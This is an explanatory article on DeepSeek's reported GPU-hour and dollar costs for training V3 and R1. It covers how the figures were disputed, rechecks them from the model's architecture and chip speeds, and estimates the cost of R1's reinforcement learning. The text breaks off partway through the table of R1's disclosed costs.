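# DeepSeek's Training Cost Claims for V3 and R1, and How They Were Tested

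## What DeepSeek reported and how the figure became disputed

DeepSeek is a Chinese artificial-intelligence company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer in 2023. In December 2024 it released DeepSeek-V3, a large language model that anyone can download, along with a technical report. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost $5.576 million at an assumed rental price. On standard tests, V3 came close to the best American models of the day. On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem step by step before answering. Within a week, the V3 cost figure had become a concern for investors and governments.

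Since then, people have argued about whether so little computing could produce such capable models. Outsiders can download and test V3 and R1, but they did not see the training. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether a model's measured abilities can confirm or refute the amount of computing its developer reports.

### What a compute figure counts

A graphics processor, or GPU, is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. A GPU-hour is one GPU working for one hour, so a thousand GPUs running for a day use 24,000 GPU-hours. GPU-hours measure how long the chips ran, while FLOPs measure how much computation they did. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOPs used to train it. In practice, chips run below their peak speed because they spend time waiting for data and for other chips. Utilisation is the share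 of peak speed that goes into the arithmetic the model needs. Training compute therefore equals GPU-hours multiplied by 3,600 seconds per hour, the chip's peak speed in FLOPs per second, and utilisation. Someone who knows the chip and the model's design can use this formula to estimate whether a reported number of GPU-hours was enough.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that make up the model. DeepSeek pretrained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. A pretrained model can continue a text but makes a poor assistant, so developers add post-training. They show the model examples of good answers and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training shifts the model towards the better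 ones.

That last step had been small for years, but it became central with R1. As Ben Thompson described it in his newsletter Stratechery on 27 January 2025, DeepSeek gave the model questions in mathematics, code and logic, let it try several answers at a time, and rewarded it for a correct result and for laying out its thinking in the right format. This reinforcement-learning stage distinguishes R1 from V3.

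V3 is also a mixture-of-experts model. Much of its network consists of many small sub-networks, called experts, and a routing step picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion, called the active parameters, for any given token. The arithmetic per token scales with the active parameters, so V3 is far cheaper to train than its total size suggests.

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales of high-end AI chips to China, and Nvidia responded with the H800, a version of its H100 for the Chinese market. The H800 has the same computing speed as the H100 but, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, slower connections between chips. This slows training runs spread over thousands of chips, which must constantly pass data among them, and V3's engineers put a great deal of work into hiding the delay. In October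 2023 the US government blocked the H800 as well. The policy analyst Gregory C. Allen told Congress in written testimony that "an enormous number" of H800s and similar chips had reached China in the year when selling them was legal. A Chinese company could therefore own thousands of H800s legally, though it had no such legal route to the H100. Nvidia later made a third chip for China, the H20, with much less computing speed. All three chips belong to the generation Nvidia calls Hopper.

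### The cost table and its exclusions

DeepSeek set out the costs in the introduction to its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024):

| Stage | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Context extension is further training that lets the model handle longer inputs, in V3's case up to 128,000 tokens. Pretraining makes up about 96% of the total, and DeepSeek's other figures for it are consistent with one another. Each trillion tokens took 3.7 days on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, or about 180,000 GPU-hours. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that gives the 2,664,000 GPU-hours in the table, or about 54 days on that cluster, which matches DeepSeek's statement that pretraining took less than two months. DeepSeek also reported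 that training never became unstable enough to force a return to an earlier saved state. The consistent figures show that the company did its arithmetic correctly, but not that the inputs were true.

DeepSeek calculated the dollar figures by assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, although it trained on its own cluster. *DeepSeek*, a report from the German technology site heise, calls that price hypothetical. At $3 per GPU-hour, the same run would cost about $8.4 million. DeepSeek's actual claim is the number of GPU-hours, so that is what anyone checking it has to test.

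DeepSeek disclosed that the costs in the table cover "only the official training" of V3 and exclude those of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation experiment trains a model with one component changed or removed to find out what that component contributes. A laboratory may run hundreds of these before it commits to a design. The 2.788 million GPU-hours therefore cover only the final run, which produced the released model, and not the research that led up to it. The reported costs also exclude salaries.

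Another gap in the report drew less notice. During post-training, DeepSeek transferred reasoning skill to V3 from what it called "the DeepSeek-R1 series of models". An early R1 model therefore existed before V3 came out, and the table omits the computing used to develop it.

### How V3's price became R1's

The first readers interpreted the figure roughly as DeepSeek had stated it. The software developer Simon Willison wrote about the paper on 26 December 2024, the day after DeepSeek put the model's files online. His blog post, *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*, called the training cost by far the most interesting detail in the paper. He compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken 30.84 million GPU-hours to train on a similar amount of text, about eleven times as many as DeepSeek's model. He concluded that a laboratory could now train a model near the frontier of 2024 for under $6 million.

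This drew little attention outside the field for a month. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January, and by Monday 27 January its app was the most downloaded on American iPhones. Nvidia's shares fell 16.9% that day and the Nasdaq index lost 3.1%, according to The Express Tribune. Nvidia lost nearly $590 billion in market value. Investors had priced in years of heavy spending on chips, and analysts expected the big American cloud companies to spend $250 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025. A $6 million model made investors wonder how much of that spending was necessary.

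Thompson pointed out in Stratechery the same day that the panic had followed R1, while the training costs had come out with V3 over Christmas. The R1 paper gave no compute figure. Journalists who wanted a cost for R1 had only one number from DeepSeek, so they probably used V3's. TechSpot described R1 as trained on 2,048 H800s for $5.576 million, which are V3's exact figures. Tom's Hardware's *DeepSeek might not be as disruptive as claimed* likewise attributed a cost of $6 million and 2,048 GPUs to R1. Fifteen months after the sell-off, The National's *Will DeepSeek's new AI model crash Nvidia's $5tn party?* (2026) still reported that DeepSeek claimed to have spent "just $6 million" training R1.

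The mistake has some basis in fact. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI training runs, explained that V3 was R1's pretraining run. DeepSeek made R1 by putting the resulting base model through a reinforcement-learning stage. R1's full cost therefore includes nearly all of V3's, plus the cost of that stage, which nobody outside the company knew in January 2025. Some rivals and analysts guessed that the stage had cost very little, and others that it had cost a considerable amount. DeepSeek gave a figure only in September 2025, when the journal *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper.

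On the day of the sell-off, TRT World's *Chinese startup DeepSeek shakes up AI landscape with budget model* quoted the Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon, who asked whether DeepSeek had really built "OpenAI for $5 million" and answered "Of course not". He and other analysts noted that the sum covered only computing power and that little was known about R1's cost.

### Four readings of the figure

By the end of January 2025, the people arguing about the figure had divided into four camps, though several belonged to more than one. Only those who suspected hidden chips had reason to think DeepSeek had misreported its GPU-hours, while the other camps could accept the reported 2.788 million GPU-hours as exact.

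Thompson argued that the figure is right for what it measures. He wrote in Stratechery that the burden of proof was "on the doubters, at least once you understand the V3 architecture". By his reckoning, 2,048 H800s could train a model with 37 billion active parameters on 14.8 trillion tokens in the time reported. He also wrote that no one could build a second DeepSeek for $5.576 million. His argument depends on one input that outsiders cannot inspect, the number of tokens. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text as it reported, the true GPU-hours would be roughly double, but the files it released would have the same size and shape.

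In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published on 29 January, Dario Amodei took the $6 million figure at face value, while noting that outsiders can verify a model's size but not the number of tokens used to train it. Amodei runs Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models, and his essay argued for tighter chip controls, so he had reasons to want DeepSeek's achievement to look ordinary. He objected to people comparing the cost of one training run with the billions that American companies spend on everything. He wrote that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, which makes V3 considerably cheaper, but by a much smaller ratio than the headlines suggested.

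Two days later, the chip-research firm SemiAnalysis made the same complaint more bluntly. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) compared treating the $6 million as the full cost to mistaking one item in a product's bill of materials for the price of the whole product. They put DeepSeek's hardware spending over its history at well above $500 million. They objected to what the $6 million left out and did not offer their own count of GPU-hours for the V3 run. TechSpot presented this objection about scope as an accusation of falsehood when it asked whether DeepSeek had really created its model at such a low cost and reported that SemiAnalysis "claims that it didn't".

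Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, made the earliest prominent statement of the more serious charge, that DeepSeek was hiding chips it should not have had. Scale AI sold training data to OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to Newsio (2025), Wang made the remarks on Thursday 23 January at the World Economic Forum in Davos, four days before the sell-off. "My understanding is that DeepSeek has about 50,000 H100s," he told CNBC (quoted in Fortune, 2025), adding that the company could not talk about them because of the export controls. Elon Musk, who owns the rival laboratory xAI, replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview.

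Wang's remark was about the chips DeepSeek owned and did not mention the 2.788 million GPU-hours. A company can own 50,000 chips and still train one model on 2,048 of them. Many people went further than Wang and concluded that the training figure was false, reasoning that a company with illegal chips would have a motive to understate its work and to say it used legal hardware.

His number was doubtful too. Thompson guessed that it came from a November 2024 post in which Dylan Patel, the founder of SemiAnalysis, credited DeepSeek with more than 50,000 *Hopper* GPUs, a label that also covers the lawful H800 and H20. heise, too, suspected that Hopper had been misread as H100. Amodei had repeated the H100 claim in interviews and corrected himself in a footnote. SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek did have about 10,000 H100s, so the correction did not settle whether chips had been smuggled.

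The closest anyone came to backing the charge with an argument was over R1. Patel and colleagues argued that DeepSeek deliberately left the amount of compute out of the R1 paper because it would show that the company had more GPUs "than their narrative suggests". They gave no evidence of this motive.

The remaining camp thought that DeepSeek had taken part of the models' capability from other companies through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Thompson wrote on 27 January that he had no proof of this, but "it would be odd if they didn't". *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025) reported on 29 January that David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had told Fox News there was "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models. He did not describe the evidence. OpenAI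 made the same allegation to the *Financial Times* but would not supply any evidence, Gizmodo noted.

If DeepSeek trained its models on data extracted from American models, as alleged, its count of GPU-hours could still be correct. But the $5.6 million figure would be a poor guide to what the capability cost, since another company would have paid for part of it. The NSA, CISA and FBI made this argument in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, an advisory they issued together in September 2026. They called the figure "misleading" because it omits the true cost of the data they allege DeepSeek extracted. The advisory lists GPT-5 among the source models for V3 and R1, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, too late for it to have contributed to the V3 of December 2024 or the R1 release that sent Nvidia's shares down.

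## Recomputing the V3 run from its architecture, data and chips

DeepSeek published enough about V3 for an outsider to check whether the chips could have done the training in the reported time. Epoch AI did this soon after R1 came out and concluded that DeepSeek was unlikely to have understated V3's cost. In 2025 DeepSeek's engineers published more details about their hardware that correct one of Epoch's inputs and allow a stricter test.

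### How much arithmetic the training needed

During training, a model handles each token in two passes. In the forward pass it predicts the next token, and each active parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOPs. In the backward pass the training software works out how to adjust each parameter to improve the prediction, which takes about 4 more. Researchers therefore estimate training compute as 6 FLOPs × active parameters × tokens. For V3 this gives:

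- 6 × 37 billion active parameters = 222 billion FLOPs per token
- 222 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs

Epoch AI rounds the total to 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs. The formula leaves out most of the computation for attention, the step in which the model compares each token with the tokens before it. That computation depends on the length of the text as well as the size of the model. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) gives a figure of about 250 billion FLOPs per token for sequences of 4,096 tokens, which raises the total to 3.7 × 10²⁴. Zhao, Deng and their colleagues all work at DeepSeek, but anyone can derive a similar number from the published design.

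The same engineers estimated that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, needs 2,448 billion FLOPs per token, almost ten times as many as V3. This difference in design therefore explains most of the elevenfold gap in GPU-hours that struck V3's first readers, and DeepSeek's chips did not have to run much faster than Meta's.

DeepSeek's cost table lists 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pretraining, exactly 14.8 times the reported 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. This suggests that the company multiplied a typical speed by the 14.8 trillion training tokens rather than adding up the hours its cluster was busy. If so, the total omits time lost to hardware faults. Zhao and colleagues note that such faults often force long training jobs to restart, so the run may have occupied the cluster for somewhat longer than 54 days.

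### What share of their peak speed the chips reached

The pretraining hours come to 9.59 billion GPU-seconds. Dividing 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs by that number gives 343 trillion FLOPs per second for each chip. Utilisation is this speed divided by the chip's peak speed, and the published checks use different values for the peak.

Nvidia sold the H800 in two versions. The PCIe version is a card that fits into an ordinary server, while the SXM version sits on a special board, computes faster and has faster links to neighbouring chips. Epoch AI assumed the PCIe version, with a peak of 1.5 quadrillion FLOPs per second in 8-bit arithmetic, and calculated a utilisation of 23%.

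Zhao and colleagues later wrote that DeepSeek uses the SXM version. They did not give its peak speed, but they reported that 432 trillion FLOPs per second was 43.73% of the chip's peak in 16-bit arithmetic, which implies a peak of about 988 trillion. The chip does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast, for a peak of about 1.98 quadrillion. On that basis, V3's utilisation was about 17%.

DeepSeek's own utilisation figures are much higher, at 39% and 44%, because its engineers divided by the 16-bit peak and included attention. Every row below describes the same run:

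| Arithmetic counted | FLOPs per second per chip | Peak speed | Utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 FLOPs per active parameter | 343 trillion | 1.5 quadrillion (PCIe, 8-bit) | 23% |
| 6 FLOPs per active parameter | 343 trillion | 1.98 quadrillion (SXM, 8-bit) | 17% |
| Including attention to earlier tokens | 385 trillion | 1.98 quadrillion (SXM, 8-bit) | 19% |
| Including attention to earlier tokens | 385 trillion | 0.99 quadrillion (SXM, 16-bit) | 39% |
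| Including attention between all tokens | 432 trillion | 0.99 quadrillion (SXM, 16-bit) | 44% |

V3's engineers did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit but kept attention and a few other parts in higher precision, so the fairest peak lies between the two SXM figures. The choice of peak affects how demanding the claim looks, but not the GPU-hours, and even the strictest version is well within what the chips could do. At 100% of the 8-bit peak, pretraining would have taken about 460,000 GPU-hours, and DeepSeek reported nearly six times that. A sceptic would have to argue that a mixture-of-experts model cannot reach even 17% of that peak on H800s.

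The 119,000 GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for context extension can also be checked. DeepSeek ran 1,000 training steps on sequences of 32,000 tokens and another 1,000 on sequences of 128,000, about 126 billion tokens in total. At the pretraining speed, these would take only about 23,000 GPU-hours. The rest comes from attention, which takes more computation per token in proportion to the length of the sequence. The two speeds that Zhao and colleagues reported, 385 and 432 trillion FLOPs per second, imply that attention takes about 30 billion FLOPs per token in sequences of 4,096 tokens if one counts only earlier tokens, and about 60 billion if one counts them all. Both figures are 32 times higher at 128,000 tokens. Scaling them by sequence length gives between 76,000 and 117,000 GPU-hours for the whole stage, and the upper end is just below what DeepSeek reported. The reported figure fits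 the model's design, though DeepSeek could have calculated it the same way.

### Why the run took so many GPU-hours

Epoch AI thought DeepSeek's figure was, if anything, high for a model with this design. Given the low utilisation, Epoch wrote, the mystery was "not why it was so cheap but why it was so expensive". People who doubted the figure thought it was too low.

Nvidia's published training speeds for its own software show that mixture-of-experts models generally use chips less efficiently than dense models. According to the archive of Nvidia's *Performance*, release 25.09 of the software trained the dense model Llama 3.1 405B on 1,024 H100s at 763 trillion FLOPs per second per chip, and V3 on the same number of H100s at 338 trillion. Those speeds are about 39% and 17% of the H100's 8-bit peak, which is the same as the H800's.

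The difference comes largely from traffic between chips. V3 has 256 experts in each of 58 layers, too many to fit on one chip, so DeepSeek spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers. In each of these layers, the routing step picks eight experts for each token. The software then has to send the token's current representation, a list of 7,168 numbers, to the chips that hold those experts and collect the results.

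Epoch AI estimated the outgoing part of this traffic for the whole run at 2 bytes per 16-bit number × 8 experts × 7,168 numbers × 58 layers × 14.8 trillion tokens, or about 10²⁰ bytes. Epoch pessimistically assumed that all of it travels over InfiniBand, the network between servers, at 50 gigabytes per second per chip. Sending it would then take more than 11 days. The results must also return during the forward pass, and the backward pass needs similar traffic. Together, these transfers could easily take longer than the entire 55-day run.

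The H800's slower links make the problem worse. Chips in the same server exchange data over NVLink, which is much faster than InfiniBand, but Nvidia cut NVLink's speed on the H800 from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second, according to Zhao and colleagues. The difficulty remains even on Nvidia's newest machines, which have far faster links. Nvidia engineers writing about training V3 on those machines explained that communication increasingly determines training speed as the arithmetic per token falls. Chips exchange data at every layer of every training step, so small delays add up until the chips have to wait.

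### What 8-bit arithmetic and overlapping saved

To cut the traffic, DeepSeek's engineers limited the routing step so that each token's eight experts sit in at most four servers. The software sends one copy of the token to each server over InfiniBand, and NVLink carries it to the right chips inside. The engineers also sent the outgoing data in 8-bit format instead of 16-bit. Sending four copies instead of eight, each half the size, would cut Epoch's estimate of 11 days to just under three. The results still travel back in 16-bit format because they need more accuracy.

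DeepSeek then overlapped most of the remaining traffic with computation. It wrote in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* that computing and communicating between servers would take about the same time. If the chips did one and then the other, they would wait about half the time. Under DeepSeek's scheduling method, DualPipe, each chip works on two batches of text at once, one in the forward pass and one in the backward pass. While the chip computes on one batch, it moves data for the other.

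Overlapping communication with computation takes up part of the chip. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the H800's 132 processing units, about 15%, for communication, so they could not do any of the model's arithmetic. Chips were also idle for about 2 seconds of the 19.9-second training step that Zhao and colleagues timed, waiting for work to reach them. About 14 seconds of the step went to the phase in which forward and backward work overlap.

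A chip can multiply 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, and the 8-bit numbers take up half the memory. But they are less precise, and errors can build up over a long run. DeepSeek found that the H800 keeps only about 14 bits of accuracy when it adds up 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test with 4,096 numbers. V3's engineers therefore moved the running total into a 32-bit format after every 128 products. They also scaled the numbers in small blocks, so that one unusually large value would not make the rest less accurate.

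Before using the method on V3, DeepSeek tested it by training two smaller models on about a trillion tokens. The models' prediction error stayed within 0.25% of the error with 16-bit arithmetic.

Doubling the speed of the multiplications does not double the speed of training, because some parts stay in higher precision and communication still takes time. Nvidia reports that in release 25.11, training V3 in 8-bit was faster than in 16-bit by 28% on the GB200 and 13% on the GB300, both newer chips than the H800. If the gain on the H800 was similar, 16-bit training would have raised V3's pretraining from 2.7 million GPU-hours to between 3.0 and 3.4 million. The gain on the H800 could have been larger or smaller, because the newer chips have a different balance between computing and communication.

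Neither technique makes the figure suspicious. Overlapping could have saved close to half of the run, and 8-bit arithmetic probably saved less than a quarter. DeepSeek has also released code for 8-bit multiplication and for communication between experts, so other engineers can run both.

### A speed that outsiders can measure

The most useful way to test the claim is to convert it to a training speed. A trillion tokens in 180,000 GPU-hours is about 1,540 tokens per second per chip. This speed doesn't depend on how much text DeepSeek used, so outsiders can test it by training a model of the same design for a few minutes.

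DeepSeek's documents are consistent with this number. The December 2024 technical report gives a batch of 15,360 sequences of up to 4,096 tokens for each training step, and the 2025 hardware paper gives a time of 19.926 seconds per step on 2,048 chips. That works out to 1,542 tokens per second per chip, or 272.8 billion tokens a day, which is the daily figure Zhao and colleagues reported. They measured this while comparing two network layouts, whose speeds differed by 0.1%. Both documents come from DeepSeek, so neither is independent confirmation of the other.

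Nvidia's tests are the closest outside measurements. Here is how the speeds compare:

| Chip | Who measured it | Number of chips | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | DeepSeek | 2,048 | 1,542 |
| H100 | Nvidia, release 25.09 | 1,024 | 1,297 |
| B200 | Nvidia, release 26.02.01 | 256 | 2,790 |
| GB200 | Nvidia, release 26.08 | 256 | 4,912 |
| GB300 | Nvidia, release 26.08 | 256 | 6,288 |

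The H100 row matters most, because the H100 is closely related to the H800. DeepSeek claimed to train 19% faster on the H800 than Nvidia's own software did on the H100, even though the H800 has slower links. This is the strongest reason in the throughput data to doubt the claim, but differences in software may explain the gap. Nvidia's software has to work for many models, whereas DeepSeek's engineers wrote theirs for this one. Nvidia also split individual layers across pairs of chips, which adds traffic, and DeepSeek avoided doing so. However, Nvidia's test was easier in one respect, because it forced the tokens to spread evenly over the experts, while in real training some experts receive more tokens than others.

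Nvidia's speed from release 25.09 was probably not the best an H100 could do. Later releases include no H100 result for V3, but they include one for Qwen3 235B, another large mixture-of-experts model. Its speed on H100s rose 36% between releases 25.09 and 26.02, from 1,204 to 1,633 tokens per second per chip. Nvidia's V3 speed would pass DeepSeek's with a little over half that gain. Software has also made training faster on newer chips. Nvidia reported that its own training software became 1.5 times faster on the GB300 in six months, and that V3 speeds in JAX, a framework developed by Google, rose nearly tenfold over a similar period.

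Even if DeepSeek had exaggerated its speed by the whole 19%, the cost would still have been close to what it reported. At Nvidia's H100 speed, V3's pretraining would have taken 3.17 million GPU-hours, or $6.3 million at DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour.

The newest results, in Nvidia's *Performance*, come from chips that did not exist when DeepSeek trained V3. A GB300 processes 6,288 tokens per second, about four times as many as one of DeepSeek's H800s. This helps explain why a run that looked remarkably cheap in 2024 would take far fewer GPU-hours today, but GB300 results cannot confirm or refute a claim about the H800.

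Nvidia's MLPerf result for DeepSeek-V3 cannot be used to check the 2.664 million GPU-hours. In June 2026 Nvidia reported that 8,192 GB300 chips had completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in 2.02 minutes, or 276 GPU-hours. MLPerf is a set of speed contests run by MLCommons, an industry group. According to MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results*, the contest measures how quickly a system can train a model to a target quality. It does not require training on 14.8 trillion tokens. At the GB300 speed in the table, 276 GPU-hours is enough for about 6 billion tokens, or 0.04% of V3's pretraining text.

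### What the released files cannot settle

Anyone who downloads V3 can confirm its size. Epoch AI used the layer shapes listed in the files to count the expert parameters: 58 layers × 256 experts × 3 weight matrices × 2,048 × 7,168, or about 653 billion. The rest of the model brings the total to 671 billion. Each token uses eight of the 256 experts plus one shared expert, so about 23 billion expert parameters are active. Attention and the remaining parts add 14 billion, which gives the 37 billion active parameters in the FLOP calculation without relying on DeepSeek's own figure.

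The figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens rests on DeepSeek's own report, which is why Amodei wrote that outsiders cannot be completely sure of the $6 million. The model's size doesn't show how much text it was trained on, because training repeatedly adjusts the same 671 billion parameters. At the reported batch size it did so about 235,000 times, and more text would have meant more adjustments but the same number of parameters. Epoch AI considered 14.8 trillion tokens reasonable and in line with other models of V3's scale, which makes the figure plausible but doesn't confirm it.

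Here is what pretraining would have taken at DeepSeek's reported speed if it had used more text:

| Tokens | Training compute (FLOPs) | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | Days on 2,048 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14.8 trillion (reported) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.66 million | $5.3 million | 54 |
| 29.6 trillion (double) | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 5.33 million | $10.7 million | 108 |
| 44.4 trillion (triple) | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 7.99 million | $16.0 million | 163 |

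An understated token count could therefore make the $5.3 million figure far too low. But even with three times the reported tokens, V3 would have needed only about a quarter of the GPU-hours that Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B, so it would keep most of its advantage.

The training dates are a weak check on the larger totals. DeepSeek released V3 in late December 2024, and Amodei wrote that the company had trained it in November and December. Training on three times the text with 2,048 chips would have had to start in July. Finishing in 54 days would have taken 6,144 chips. Zhao and colleagues wrote that their network could have connected up to 16,384 GPUs, but that policy and regulatory constraints had limited them to just over two thousand. If that is true, DeepSeek could not have trained on that much text in two months on that cluster. But the cluster size is also DeepSeek's own claim, and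 Amodei gave no source for his dates.

The calculation also cannot show which chips DeepSeek used. The H800 and H100 have the same peak speed, and Nvidia's result for the H100 is within 20% of DeepSeek's for the H800, so secretly training V3 on smuggled H100s could have taken almost the same number of GPU-hours. The calculation therefore can neither prove nor rule out the suspicion that DeepSeek used hidden chips.

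The files also contain no record of earlier attempts. Zhao and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek tests each new technique on small models, does minimal tuning at large scale and then combines everything in a single full run. Some of these tests were substantial. One of the models in the 8-bit trial was about the size of DeepSeek-V2, the company's previous model, which needs 155 billion FLOPs per token. Training a model that size on a trillion tokens would take about 4% of the arithmetic in V3's pretraining, and the trial needed both an 8-bit and a 16-bit version. DeepSeek stated that its cost table excludes this work.

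A failed attempt at V3 itself would be harder to detect. Only internal records such as training logs could confirm DeepSeek's statement that the run never had to go back to an earlier saved state. If DeepSeek had abandoned a first attempt after a month and started again, the finished model would show no sign of it, and the company could have left that month out of what it called "the official training".

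## What R1's reinforcement learning cost

For most of 2025, outsiders had to estimate the cost of R1's reinforcement-learning stage from DeepSeek's description of the method. In January, Epoch AI estimated it at about $1 million. DeepSeek published its own figure, $294,000, in September. Epoch's estimate was too high by a factor of three or four, which is reasonable for an estimate of this kind, but two of the numbers behind it were off by much larger factors.

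### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek trained two reasoning models, R1-Zero and then R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team applied reinforcement learning to V3-Base, the version of V3 without post-training. For R1-Zero, the team skipped the usual first step of training the model on example answers, because they suspected that human examples would limit what it could discover. They used about 80,000 questions in mathematics, coding, science and logic, all with answers that software could check. R1-Zero became far better at competition mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English.

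R1 was meant to fix those faults. DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in five steps:

1. **Cold-start data.** R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each of a few thousand problems. The team kept the correct, readable ones and had V3 rewrite them in a more natural style, with human annotators checking the results. They then trained V3-Base on these examples.
2. **First reinforcement-learning stage.** This used the same number of questions and answers per step as R1-Zero, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
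3. **Supervised data.** The resulting model wrote solutions to a much larger set of problems, and the team kept about 600,000 correct ones. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual answers and other tasks, partly from V3's own post-training data.
4. **Supervised training.** The team trained V3-Base on these 800,000 or so examples, going through them two or three times.
5. **Second reinforcement-learning stage.** This ran for 1,700 steps. In the last 400, the reward also came from models trained to judge whether an answer was helpful and harmless.

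*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), an outside study of the model's reasoning, points out that step 4 started again from V3-Base, not from the model that step 2 produced. R1-Zero and the first-stage model therefore influenced R1 only through the text they generated. Most of the computing in DeepSeek's cost table for R1 went into R1-Zero, whose trained parameters are not part of R1.

### Group relative policy optimisation

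DeepSeek used a method called group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, for all of this reinforcement learning. It had introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a much smaller model. One round works as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same question. For R1-Zero the group had 16.
2. Software scores each answer. A correct answer to a mathematics problem gets 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and a separate reward covers the format.
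3. Each score becomes an "advantage", which is the score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. Training adjusts the parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are wrong, they all get an advantage of zero and the model learns nothing from the question. This is one reason the method needs a base model strong enough to get some answers right from the start.

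Two safeguards stop the model from changing too quickly. Let ρ be the probability of an answer under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it, and let A be the answer's advantage. Training maximises the average of min(ρA, clip(ρ)A) − βD, where clip(ρ) limits ρ to a fixed range, D measures how far the model has moved from a saved reference copy, and β weights that penalty. The team replaced the reference copy every 400 steps.

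GRPO uses less memory and computing than proximal policy optimisation, the standard method, because it doesn't train a second model of about the same size to predict the reward. It uses the group's average score instead. In DeepSeek's own test on a 16-billion-parameter model, the standard method came close to GRPO after careful tuning, so these savings are GRPO's main benefit.

Almost all of the cost comes from generating the answers and training on them, so it depends on the total number of tokens generated, which is steps × questions per step × answers per question × average answer length.

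### Epoch AI's estimate

Epoch AI filled in that formula in January 2025:

- 8,000 steps × 1,024 questions × 64 answers × 4,000 tokens ≈ 2.1 trillion tokens
- 2.1 trillion tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8 FLOPs ≈ 6 × 10²³ FLOPs

Epoch raised the usual figure of 6 FLOPs per active parameter per token to 8 because of V3's attention mechanism. When V3 generates an answer one token at a time, attention at 4,000 tokens takes about as much compute as the rest of the forward pass. That doubles the compute for generation from 2 FLOPs to 4, and the backward pass adds the usual 4.

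Epoch's total was 6.1 × 10²³ FLOPs, about a fifth of the computation used to pretrain V3. At the speed V3's chips reached in pretraining, that would take roughly 490,000 GPU-hours and cost about $1 million at $2 an hour. Epoch considered doubling the figure to allow for R1's later stages, but it also thought its token count might be too high. It settled on $1 million for everything between V3 and R1 and said this estimate was about equally likely to be too high or too low.

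Epoch read the number of steps and the average length from the R1 paper's charts. The paper did not give the number of questions or answers per step, so Epoch took both from *DeepSeekMath*. It named the figure of 1,024 questions as its biggest source of uncertainty and thought 512 was quite plausible, which would halve the cost. But *DeepSeekMath* gives only a "training batch size" of 1,024 and 64 outputs per question, without specifying whether the batch size counts questions or answers. If it counted answers, there were 16 questions per step, and this alone made Epoch's total 64 times too high.

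Epoch checked its result in two ways. First, it checked whether the run could have finished in a reasonable time. DeepSeek was serving R1 to users at around 50 tokens per second per request, and at that speed, writing 8,000 answers of 4,000 tokens one after another would take seven to eight days. Second, it used DeepSeek's prices to check the cost. Buying 2 trillion output tokens from V3 would have cost $2.2 million at the original price and $600,000 at the discounted one, which is near Epoch's estimate of $1 million. This second check relied on the same 2 trillion token count as the estimate, so it could not have exposed a mistake in the batch size.

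### The argument from silence

Patel and colleagues argued that reinforcement learning like R1's needs a considerable amount of compute, especially to generate synthetic data (training examples written by a model). They therefore suspected that the missing figure hid extra GPUs.

There are good reasons to doubt this. The same article attributed R1's quick success to reasoning training bringing large gains for less compute than pretraining, which makes a huge hidden figure less likely. The January paper was also less detailed than the V3 report in general, and omitted the batch size as well as the compute. Even Epoch's estimate of 490,000 GPU-hours did not require hidden chips, because it equals about ten days on the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek had already disclosed.

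### What DeepSeek disclosed in September 2025

DeepSeek published the cost in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025):

| Item | Chips and time | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 512 H800s for about 198 hours | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the supervised data | Not given | 5,000 | $10,000 |
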